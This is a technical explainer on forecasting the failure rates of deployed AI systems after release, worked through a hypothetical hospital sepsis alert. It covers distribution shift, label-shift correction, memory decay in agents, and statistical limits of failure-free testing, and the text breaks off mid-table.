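# Forecasting the failure rates of deployed AI systems that degrade or face changed conditions

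## What an in-service failure rate is and why it can change

Developers test an AI system before release, and people then use it for months or years. During that time, its users and input data change and engineers alter the software around it, even though the model itself may stay the same. Forecasting the in-service failure rate means predicting, from what developers know at release, how often the system will fail later. Engineers have worked on this problem for conventional software for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

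The running example is a hypothetical hospital that scores patients at admission for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The score is the probability of sepsis within 48 hours, estimated from the patient's age, vital signs and blood results. A nurse gets an alert if the score passes a cutoff.

A failure is an output or action that breaks a stated requirement, as judged by a stated procedure. For a sepsis alert system, the requirement might be that the alert fires for every patient who develops sepsis within 48 hours and for nobody else, and the procedure might be a doctor's review of the chart. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) calls the judging procedure the oracle and distinguishes it from the failure itself, because a review can miss real failures or flag acceptable outputs. If the reviewing doctors tighten their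 criteria, the measured failure rate rises even though the alert system works as before.

The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, and the unit must be stated. It is usually the request (or, in the hospital, the patient) for systems that answer separate requests, and may be the hour or the mile for systems that run continuously. A count of known defects can't replace the failure rate, because some defects cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

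How often a fault causes a failure depends on the inputs the system receives in service. The operational profile is the probability distribution of those inputs. Two hospitals can use the same clinical score and have different failure rates because they admit different patients.

Age is the time since the system was last trained or updated on current data, which is close to the definition Vela and colleagues use in their replay experiments. Label latency is the delay between an output and its label, which is the verified correct outcome. This delay is at least 48 hours for the sepsis score. It is a year for a score that predicts death within a year, so the newest failure rate available for that score describes patients who were scored a year ago.

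The hazard rate is the rate of failure at a given moment among systems or runs that have not yet failed. It can fall even when nothing has improved. Suppose 1,000 runs of a software agent on hard tasks fail at 10% an hour, and another 1,000 on easy tasks fail at 1% an hour. In the first hour, 5.5% of all runs fail. By the eleventh hour, the hazard rate is about 3.5%, because most of the hard runs have already failed and most of the remaining runs are easy ones.

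### The quantity to be forecast

Let x be an input and y its correct outcome. Let P_t be the distribution of inputs and outcomes in service at time t, and let s_t be the whole system at that time: the model's weights (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour), the prompts, the stored memory, the serving software and the hardware. Let ℓ equal 1 when an output breaks the requirement and 0 when it does not. The expected failure rate at time t is then

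$$R(t) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\left[\,\ell(s_t(x),\,y)\,\right]$$

R(t) is the failure rate of the system as it is at time t, on the cases that arise at time t. Zhao gives the version for a frozen system, which adds up the probabilities of all the demands on which the system fails. For image classifiers and similar components, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) writes the same quantity as an integral over the input space. Forecasting R(t) is hard because both the cases and the system can change over time, as the subscript t on each indicates.

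A pre-deployment test runs the release-day system s_0 on a set of test cases. Call their distribution Q, and call the failure rate on them R_Q. The gap between the test result and the later failure rate splits in two:

$$R(t) - R_Q = \left[R(0) - R_Q\right] + \left[R(t) - R(0)\right]$$

The first bracket is the mismatch between test cases and real cases on release day. It disappears if developers sample test cases from the operational profile, but they often don't. Zhao points out that many benchmarks consist of difficult tasks chosen to expose weaknesses. The second bracket covers everything that changes after release. Adding test cases reduces the sampling error in R_Q but doesn't change either bracket. So a test can at best estimate R(0), and only to the extent that its inputs resemble the real ones.

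### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in service. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how clinical systems degrade, classifies shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes.

In covariate shift the mix of inputs P(x) changes, while P(y|x), the right answer for each input, stays the same. Say the sepsis score errs on 1% of common cases and on 10% of rare ones, such as patients with suppressed immune systems. At release, 90% of admissions are common cases:

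0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% of patients

Then a nearby cancer centre closes and its patients come to this hospital, so that the once-rare cases make up 40% of admissions:

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6% of patients

The failure rate has more than doubled even though the model has not changed. If failures are independent, the chance of no failures in 100 patients drops from about 15% to about 1%.

Real systems show error gaps at least this wide. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If 90% of questions came from the first set and 10% from the second, the error rate would be 12.7% per question. With a 60/40 mix, it would be 23.4%. Nobody measured those mixes in real use, so the figures illustrate how sensitive the rate is to the mix but don't measure what any user experienced.

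Covariate shift is the easiest of the three to forecast. Someone who knows the error rate in each group and can predict the new mix can do the calculation above in advance. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) sets up its assessment this way and represents the operational profile as a list of probabilities, one per group of inputs. However, the cases within each group must be similar in difficulty. If the cancer centre's patients are sicker than the immune-suppressed patients in the test, the 10% error rate no longer applies to them.

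In label shift, the frequency of each outcome, P(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, an outbreak might double the share of admitted patients who develop sepsis from 10% to 20%, while septic patients' records look the same as before. If a sepsis score misses 20% of septic patients and raises a false alert for 5% of the others, its failure rate rises from 6.5% to 8% of patients. If its miss rate were below its false-alert rate, the same outbreak would lower the failure rate, so a shift does not always degrade performance.

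The outbreak also makes the score's probabilities wrong. By Bayes' rule, a patient whose chart used to imply a 20% risk now has a 36% risk, but the score is still 20%. The score has lost calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model built in a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate underestimates risk in one with a 20% rate. Label shift therefore does change the correct probability for a given chart, but anyone can calculate the new probability from the old one and the two sepsis rates.

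Such a calculation isn't possible under concept drift, where P(y|x), the relation between inputs and outcomes, changes. For example, the hospital may adopt a guideline that counts more patients as septic, or doctors may start giving a drug on arrival that stops infections that used to progress. Two identical charts from a year apart can then have different right answers, and neither the charts nor the old test results show how much the relation has changed. The three types of change are idealisations, and a pandemic can cause all of them at once.

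### Five ways a system with unchanged weights gets worse

All the shifts above come from changes in the world, the most familiar cause of degradation. New patients, diseases and treatments arrive unevenly as calendar time passes, whether or not anyone uses the score. Guan and colleagues distinguish abrupt changes, which cause a sharp drop in performance, from gradual ones, which can go unnoticed without continuous monitoring.

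The data feed can also change while the patients stay the same. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) lists noisy data, contaminated data and faulty sensors among the causes of failure. Suppose the hospital's laboratory starts reporting lactate, a blood marker of severe infection, in millimoles per litre, but the score was built for milligrams per decilitre. A dangerous 36 now arrives as a 4, which looks better than normal. This resembles covariate shift because the recorded inputs have moved, but it is worse because a recorded 4 no longer means what it did before. A change like this is a discrete event, whereas a sensor can lose accuracy slowly with time or use.

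Stored memory is a newer cause. It affects AI agents, in which a language model carries out tasks over many sessions and keeps notes between them. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested ten memory designs with the models' weights frozen. Some of the decline built up with use, because summaries lost details each time the agent rewrote them and similar entries crowded out the relevant one. In one simple design, which kept its whole history word for word, accuracy on facts still in the store fell by 37 percentage points between session 8 and session 50. Other declines followed events, such as a change in a fact or a new model taking over the notes. The sessions were computer-generated, so the experiment shows that stored memory can cause these declines but doesn't measure how large they are with real users.

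Memory can improve an agent's performance at first and later worsen it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had agents distil lessons from batches of past tasks and keep rewriting them. On a set of simulated science tasks, performance peaked near the twentieth update and declined through the hundredth. Use causes this decline, so an agent that sits idle for a year gets no closer to it.

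An agent's memory also undermines a standard assumption of testing. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of failure-free operation over a given number of future tasks. Its model requires each task to start in a fresh session, and the paper states that agents with memory violate this requirement.

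The operator can change the system without changing the model's weights, through discrete events that can be dated. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that, from 5 August 2025, sent 0.8% of requests for one Claude model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. On 29 August a routine change in load balancing sent more requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. (These figures count misrouted requests, and the number of failed answers is unknown.) A change to a prompt can also make answers worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added an instruction to its coding tool that limited the length of replies. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression, but a broader set of tests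 later revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after release. Customers who used the same models directly, without the coding tool, were unaffected.

Lastly, hardware develops faults. The troublesome kind is silent data corruption, which *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines as incorrect results from a processor without any hardware indication of an error. Meta (2025) reports about one fault per thousand devices. Converting this to failures per request requires knowing how many outputs a faulty chip corrupts. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) traces some of these faults to manufacturing defects and others to components that degrade with age, and notes that they may be permanent or come and go.

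Unlike chips and sensors, a model's weights cannot wear out. Guan and colleagues write about "AI aging" and Zhu and colleagues about aging agents, but the word is shorthand. A file of weights left on a disk for ten years still holds the same numbers, and with the same inputs, software and settings, it gives the same distribution of outputs.

A forecast of R(t) needs a unit for t. Hong and colleagues argue that use cycles, calls to the algorithm or miles driven may suit an AI system better than calendar time. For an agent with memory, a forecast of the failure rate "after six months" means little without an estimate of how many sessions those months will contain. When the operator changes the system, R(t) moves in steps, so a smooth trend line will be wrong nearly everywhere. A forecaster would need to know how often the operator ships changes and how much harm a typical bad change does.

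### Why one test date gives no slope

Suppose the hospital tests its score on 100,000 patients before release and finds a failure rate of 1.9%, with a margin of error of less than 0.1 percentage points. After release, R(t) might stay at 1.9%, or it might climb by 0.2 percentage points a month and reach 4.3% after a year. The failure rate on release day is the same in both cases, so the test results are equally likely in both and cannot favour either, however many patients are tested. The test therefore does not change an assessor's beliefs about the slope of R(t), unless the assessor already believed that the slope depends on the starting level.

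There is little research on this question, at least for agents. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on the validation of agents and related systems, placing 105 under behavioural evaluation and 14 under temporal validity, meaning whether evidence still holds as time passes. Paper counts are only a rough guide to what a field knows, but this difference is large.

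Forecasters therefore have to get information about the slope from something other than the test. One source is replayed history, in which researchers train a model on data up to some past date, freeze it, and run it on data from the years that followed. This requires an archive with dates and verified outcomes, and it measures how fast the world changed in the past. Another source is the service record of earlier versions, which helps if the new version declines the way the old ones did. Without either, the forecaster has to assume something about how R(t) behaves, and quoting the test result as the expected failure rate in service assumes that the slope is zero.

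## What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal about errors

After release, the hospital's engineers get each new chart and its score straight away, but the verified outcome arrives at least 48 hours later. In general, they can't calculate the current failure rate from the charts and scores alone, however many charts they collect.

To see why, suppose they have unlimited data of every kind except current outcomes. They know the distribution Q(x, y) of test cases and their outcomes, the distribution P_t(x) of the charts arriving now, and the release-day system s_0, which nobody has altered. They lack only P_t(y|x), the chance that a patient with a given chart is septic today. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would pin down its value. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*,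 prove that, for an arbitrary classifier,

$$R(t)\ \text{is identifiable} \iff Q(x,y)\ \text{and}\ P_t(x)\ \text{leave only one possible}\ P_t(y\mid x)$$

Anyone who knew P_t(y|x), the probability of each outcome y given inputs x among current patients, could also build the best possible predictor for those patients, so estimating the error is as hard as finding that predictor. Therefore, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Each method depends on some assumption, stated or not, about how the world has changed.

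### Two worlds with the same data

Half of the proof is short: if the engineers know P_t(y|x), they can calculate the error directly. For the other half, suppose that two versions of it, P and P′, both fit the data. Take a classifier that answers "no sepsis" for every chart on which sepsis is likelier under P than under P′, and "sepsis" for every chart on which it is less likely. Its error under P is higher by

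$$R_P - R_{P'} = \int \left|P(1\mid x)-P'(1\mid x)\right|\,P_t(x)\,dx \;>\; 0$$

where 1 stands for sepsis. The engineers have identical data in both worlds, so any method gives them the same estimate in both, and the estimate is wrong in at least one.

This proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the two worlds. For another classifier the differences might cancel out, so the theorem doesn't imply that a system's error changes whenever the right answers do. But the gap can be large for an ordinary system too.

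Suppose the sepsis alert fails for 20 of every 1,000 patients, or 2%. Another 100 have slightly raised lactate and no fever. They get no alert, which is correct because none of them is septic under the hospital's definition. Then the hospital adopts a guideline that counts all 100 as septic. The system now misses them, so it fails for 120 of every 1,000, or 12%. The charts, alerts and scores are the same as before, so an estimate of the failure rate based on the system's confidence doesn't change, and neither does an alarm based on disagreement between two fixed models.

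Without any assumption about the new outcomes, the failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. If a doctor asserts that the right answer has changed for at most 3% of patients, the range narrows to between 0% and 5%, provided that the mix of charts is the same. The doctor has to base that 3% limit on medical knowledge, because it can't be worked out from the charts.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for systems that return a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. They allow any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and unlimited unlabelled inputs. They construct two worlds with the same inputs and the same old labels, but in some region of inputs, a certain answer is correct in only one world. A method that has to be reliable in both worlds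 must include that answer throughout much of the region, so its sets are needlessly large in the world where that answer is wrong. Extra inputs make the estimate of P_t(x) more precise but do not solve this problem.

Labels solve this problem, and sometimes a few are enough. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes an example in which the inputs stay the same while random errors corrupt the labels evenly. The system's new accuracy is then a single number, which a labelled sample can estimate. The hospital also needs few labels if it only wants to tell a 2% failure rate from a 12% one. Doctors could review 100 randomly chosen charts and conclude that the rate has risen if they find six or more failures. This rule gives the wrong answer about 1.5% of the time, whether the true rate is 2% or 12%. More precise estimates need more labels.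 In Han and colleagues' setting, halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many.

### Reweighting test results under covariate shift

Han and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out guarantees under narrower assumptions. Covariate shift is one of these. It sets P_t(y|x) equal to Q(y|x), which the engineers know from testing. They can then rewrite the average over current patients as a weighted average over test patients:

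$$R(t)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\frac{P_t(x,y)}{Q(x,y)}\,\ell(s_0(x),y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\frac{P_t(x)\,P_t(y\mid x)}{Q(x)\,Q(y\mid x)}\,\ell(s_0(x),y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\frac{P_t(x)}{Q(x)}\,\ell(s_0(x),y)\right]$$

The two conditional probabilities cancel because they are equal by assumption. The remaining ratio, P_t(x)/Q(x), is the importance weight, and estimating it requires only unlabelled charts.

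In the cancer-centre example, a test on 1,000 patients would include 900 common cases with 9 failures and 100 rare cases with 10 failures. When the centre closes, common cases go from 90% of admissions to 60%, so their weight is 2/3. Rare cases go from 10% to 40%, so their weight is 4. The weighted count is 9 × 2/3 + 10 × 4 = 46 failures per 1,000 patients, or 4.6%, as before.

Chow (2022) points out in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* that large weights make the estimate noisy. Here each failure among the rare cases moves the estimate by 0.4 percentage points. Chance alone typically changes the number of such failures by about three in either direction, which moves the estimate by 1.2 points.

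The method fails for inputs that never occurred in testing, because Q(x) is zero there and the weight is undefined. If the cancer centre sends patients on a new cell therapy and the test included nobody like them, the old results can't be reweighted to cover them. If these patients make up 5% of admissions, the overall failure rate is uncertain by 5 percentage points even if the engineers know everything else exactly. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) calls the requirement that old data cover all new cases a rather strong assumption.

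Another difficulty is that a chart with dozens of measurements is nearly always unique, so the engineers can't estimate the two distributions well. They may be tempted to reweight by a few variables instead, such as age and ward. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) warns against this kind of simplification, because covariate shift may hold for the whole chart but not for part of it. For example, the 70-year-olds arriving now may be sicker than those in the test, as the cancer centre's patients might be.

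Test outcomes can also be incomplete. For example, doctors may order the tests that confirm sepsis only for patients they already suspect of having it. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) derives an estimate that corrects for both this selective labelling and covariate shift. Given its assumptions, pre-release labels and current inputs are enough to identify the failure rate.

Engineers also use reweighting to train a replacement model for the new population, but it is less dependable for this purpose. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that some tasks look identical in the available data, yet reweighting greatly improves the new model in one and badly harms it in another. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that, for the same training problem, the total amount of data required grows without limit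 as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions, although most of that data can be unlabelled.

### Correcting for a new outcome rate under label shift

Label shift allows a different calculation that starts from the system's outputs. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces it with the example of a pneumonia model. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for months the model flags about that share. In January it flags 5%. The true rate may not be 5%, because the model misses some cases and flags some healthy people, but the test results show how often it makes each error.

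The correction works because the model's output depends on the patient's condition only through the inputs. If septic patients' charts look the same as before, the system alerts for the same share of septic patients as in testing. The same holds for everyone else. Let h be the share of septic patients who get an alert, f the share of other patients who get one, and π the current sepsis rate. The alert rate a is then

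$$a = h\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{a-f}{h-f}$$

Given π, the failure rate is π(1 − h) + (1 − π)f. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) derives this formula separately for each demographic group.

The earlier score, for example, misses 20% of septic patients and raises a false alert for 5% of the others. Before the outbreak, 10% of patients were septic and the system alerted for 12.5% of all patients. Now it alerts for 20%. The formula gives a sepsis rate of (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 20% and a failure rate of 8%, without requiring a doctor to review any new charts.

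For more than two outcomes, Lipton and colleagues replace h and f with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the system gives each output for each true outcome. They invert the matrix to solve for the new outcome rates. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) also states that the matrix must have an inverse for the rates to be identifiable. With two outcomes, this means h and f must differ. The closer they are, the more an error in the alert rate is magnified. If h is 30% and f is 20%, an error of one percentage point in the alert rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimated sepsis rate. The test data must also include every outcome that occurs in service.

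The correction gives wrong estimates if the confusion matrix itself has changed. Suppose sepsis is still at 10%, but a batch of faulty thermometers makes healthy patients look feverish and raises the false-alert rate from 5% to 13.3%. The system again alerts for 20% of patients, and the formula again gives a sepsis rate of 20% and a failure rate of 8%. The true failure rate is 14%, because missed cases are 2% of all patients and false alerts are 12%.

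Lipton and colleagues describe a partial check for label shift. The engineers reweight the old labelled charts to match the estimated outcome rates, then compare them with the new charts. A difference larger than sampling error is evidence against label shift, but agreement doesn't establish it. When the new guideline raised the failure rate from 2% to 12%, the charts stayed the same, so this check would have missed the change.

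### One rise in alerts, three failure rates

Assuming covariate shift leads to another estimate of the failure rate from the same rise in alerts. In testing, 64% of patients with an alert were septic, so 36% of alerts were false. Among patients without an alert, 2.3% were septic. If these shares still hold and the system now alerts for 20% of patients, the failure rate is 0.20 × 36% + 0.80 × 2.3%, or about 9%.

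| Why alerts rose from 12.5% to 20% of patients | Sepsis rate | Failure rate per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis became more common, and septic patients' charts look the same | 20% | 8% |
| More high-risk patients arrive, and the risk for a given chart is the same | 14.6% | 9% |
| Faulty thermometers cause more false alerts | 10% | 14% |

The engineers can't use the alert rate to choose between these rows. Looking at full charts helps somewhat, because label shift limits what the new mix of charts can look like. Covariate shift allows any mix of the kinds of chart covered in testing, so an observer without labels can never refute it if all the new charts are of those kinds.

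Garg and colleagues give an example in which the observer knows the input distributions exactly. Each of two classes produces inputs that follow a bell curve, and the proportions of the two curves change after release. Both label shift and covariate shift fit the new inputs perfectly, but they generally imply different error rates. (The paper claims that the rates differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. They coincide if the classes were equally common in testing and the classifier's cutoff is midway between the curves.)

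Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, also finds that the two assumptions tend to give conspicuously different estimates. He recommends assuming covariate shift if the inputs cause the outcome and label shift if the outcome causes the inputs. A sepsis chart contains both kinds of input, since old age makes sepsis more likely and sepsis causes fever. Tasche shows that unlabelled data don't uniquely determine the parameters of a model that allows both shifts at once, which might suit such a chart, without further assumptions.

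### Whether real shifts are milder than the theory allows

These theorems describe what could happen, but real changes may be milder. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, observe that many models seem to work well on data very different from their training data, although the usual theory rarely guarantees this. They assume the inputs can be summarised in a way that makes old and new cases look alike while keeping the information needed to classify them.

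Unlabelled data can then be very useful. In one of their examples, either the horizontal or the vertical position of a point is enough to classify the old data. The new points line up with the old ones in only one of these directions, so a learner can pick the right direction without labels. In another example, the new points line up equally well in both, and only labels can show which is right. Their argument makes it plausible that unlabelled data often suffice, but the guarantee still depends on an assumption about how new outcomes relate to new inputs, and unlabelled data alone can't confirm that assumption.

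A harmful shift can also happen without an adversary. The guideline in the two-worlds example could be written by a committee that wants to catch more sepsis. Whether such changes are rare enough to ignore is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a hospital and a photo-sorting service.

Garg and colleagues propose an estimator called average thresholded confidence. They report good results on many benchmarks but accept that it must fail on some shifts. Many of those benchmarks use photographs with added noise or blur, which changes the inputs but mostly leaves the right answers the same. Good results on them are therefore weak evidence that the estimator would work when a hospital redefines sepsis, which changes the right answers.

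Better evidence would come from real deployments that researchers picked before anyone knew how accurate the estimates would be. The researchers would record each estimate at the time and later check it against verified outcomes for a random sample of cases. The right answers would also need to change in these deployments about as often as they do in practice.

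## What failure-free testing proves about the failure rate in service

Before release, the engineers can count the system's failures directly by testing it on past patients whose outcomes doctors have verified. If they find none, the true failure rate is probably not zero, but it can't be very high, because a system that fails often would have failed at least once.

Let p be the chance of failure on each request. Suppose the engineers draw n requests at random from the operational profile, and that failures are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

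$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The result is called the rule of three, and it says that n requests without a failure support a failure rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. About 3,000 failure-free requests support a rate below 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so the engineers need about 4,600 failure-free requests to support the same bound. The rule is only useful for systems much more reliable than the sepsis alert, which fails for about 2% of patients and would fail about 60 times in 3,000 cases.

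Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" in a bound means that if the failure rate were above it, a test with no failures would happen at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. Suppose a company tests 100 candidate systems, of which 10 fail on 1 request in 10,000 and 90 fail on 1 request in 1,000. In a test of 3,000 requests, about 74% of the better systems (7.4 systems) and about 5% of the worse ones (4.5 systems) pass without a failure. So about 38% of the systems that pass have the higher failure rate. To calculate that 38%, the company has to know what share of all the candidates were better systems.

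The same reasoning covers tests with some failures. If k requests fail out of n, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, the engineers need about 4,700 requests if one fails, 6,300 if two fail and 10,500 if five fail. They should choose the length of the test in advance. Suppose they plan for 3,000 requests, see one failure and extend the test to 4,700 in the hope of seeing no more. A system that fails on exactly 1 request in 1,000 then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to nearly 8%.

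### Failure rates too low to demonstrate

Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower requires a test ten times as long. Such testing is practical for moderate targets. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. The software-based part of its protection system had a target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, and a hardwired backup had a target of 1 in 10,000. Demonstrating even the stricter target with 99% confidence takes only about 46,000 failure-free demands.

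Flight-control software has to be far more reliable than that. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

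Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could reach the target faster by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

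These times are so long partly because a flight-control system receives inputs at least ten times a second. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. A hospital score is closer to this case than to an autopilot, since a computer can process thousands of stored charts quickly. But as Butler and Finelli point out, someone also has to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

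*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also says that the requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers of the most critical software don't usually demonstrate rigorously that they have met them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software with the strictest requirements, but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

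The best-known calculation of this kind for AI systems is about self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. In a 2016 study that Zhao and colleagues use as their point of comparison, RAND Corporation researchers calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to support a rate at least as low with 95% confidence. This matches the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo, one of the largest operators, had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Cars will also have some fatal accidents in any test as long as 275 million miles. When the RAND researchers allowed for fatalities and asked for a rate 20% lower than human drivers', the required distance rose to about 5 billion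 miles.

### Adding prior beliefs without inventing them

Engineers usually have evidence about a system besides its test results. They may have verified a simple backup that stops the car when the main software makes a mistake, or seen similar designs work well for years. In Bayesian inference, an assessor expresses this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and then updates the prior with the test results.

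A full prior requires an opinion about how likely every possible failure rate is. Few people have one, so assessors often choose a curve for its mathematical convenience. This choice hardly matters when the data contain plenty of failures, but when they contain none, the result can depend heavily on details of the curve that nobody has any reason to believe.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to road testing, the assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. The assessor also sets a lower limit on the rate for any car, such as one fatality in 10^15 miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Infinitely many priors fit these assertions, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim that the failure rate is below a required bound p.

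For a failure-free test, this worst-case prior has only two points. The whole probability θ sits exactly at ε, because among the rates that meet the goal, this is the one least likely to produce a clean test. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above p. There the claim is false, but only barely, so the system has the best possible chance of passing anyway. Bayes' rule then gives the lowest confidence that the assessor can have in the claim:

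$$\Pr(\text{rate}\le p \mid n\ \text{without failure})\;\ge\;\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The company with 100 candidate systems had this prior, with θ at 10%, ε at 1 in 10,000 and p at 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 requests without a failure, the formula gives 62%, which matches the earlier count. Reaching 95% takes about 5,700 failure-free requests.

For road testing, Zhao and colleagues set a goal of 100 times safer than human drivers and calculate how many fatality-free miles would show the cars are at least as safe as humans. They give results for θ at 10% and 90%, and the other two rows below come from the same formula.

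| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers | Fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence that they are at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor with 50% prior confidence needs about as many miles as in RAND's calculation, while one who starts at 95% needs no road test, so the required mileage depends heavily on the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a company could justify strong prior confidence with a separately verified safety system and records of how similar systems turned out. However, their 90% is an illustration, and they acknowledge that how to support beliefs this strong is still an open question. No amount of failure-free driving can support a rate lower than ε, because the floor is the only thing the assessor asserted about lower rates.

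The conservative calculation requires many more miles once a failure occurs. After one fatality, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, while an assessor whose prior treats all rates as equally likely needs only 1.15 billion. The difference arises because, after a failure, the worst-case prior shifts 90% of its probability to the lowest rate allowed, one fatality in 10^15 miles. A fatality during the test would be extraordinarily unlikely at that rate, so seeing one counts heavily against the system.

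### Restarting the count after a fix

Suppose a test requires 4,602 failure-free demands and the software fails on the 1,000th. The developers find the fault, fix it and start again from zero. This is less strict than it looks, because it discards the failure along with the 999 successes. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recount Littlewood and Wright's 1997 argument against restarting the count. It's more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and to assume that the fix changed nothing.

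Littlewood and Wright measured success by the chance that the software handles its next m demands without failing. If all failure probabilities were equally likely beforehand, then after n clean demands this chance is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

Under this prior, a system that has handled 4,602 demands without failure has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failure and an 82% chance of handling the next 1,000. Even if nothing changes, a failure-free test gives only a 50% chance that an equally long period in service will also be free of failures.

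With one failure on the record, the software needs 9,229 demands in total for the same 99% chance of handling the next 46. If the failure came on the 1,000th demand, that leaves 8,229 more, compared with 4,602 if the developers restart. If it came on the last demand of the planned test, keeping the record requires 4,627 more, still slightly more than restarting. Restarting is therefore more lenient no matter when in the planned test the failure happens.

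The assumption that a fix changes nothing is cautious, since most fixes probably help. But a fix can also introduce a new fault, and a developer who wants credit for an improvement should have evidence of it. The case for caution is stronger for a machine-learning model, because retraining it to remove one error may change its answers on many other inputs.

Salako and Muhammad repeat the calculation with much weaker beliefs. Their assessor keeps only the probabilities that the equal-likelihood prior gives to three ranges of failure probability: up to 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. They then look for the worst prior that matches those three probabilities.

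| Failures during the test | Total demands needed, all failure probabilities equally likely | Total demands needed, worst-case prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
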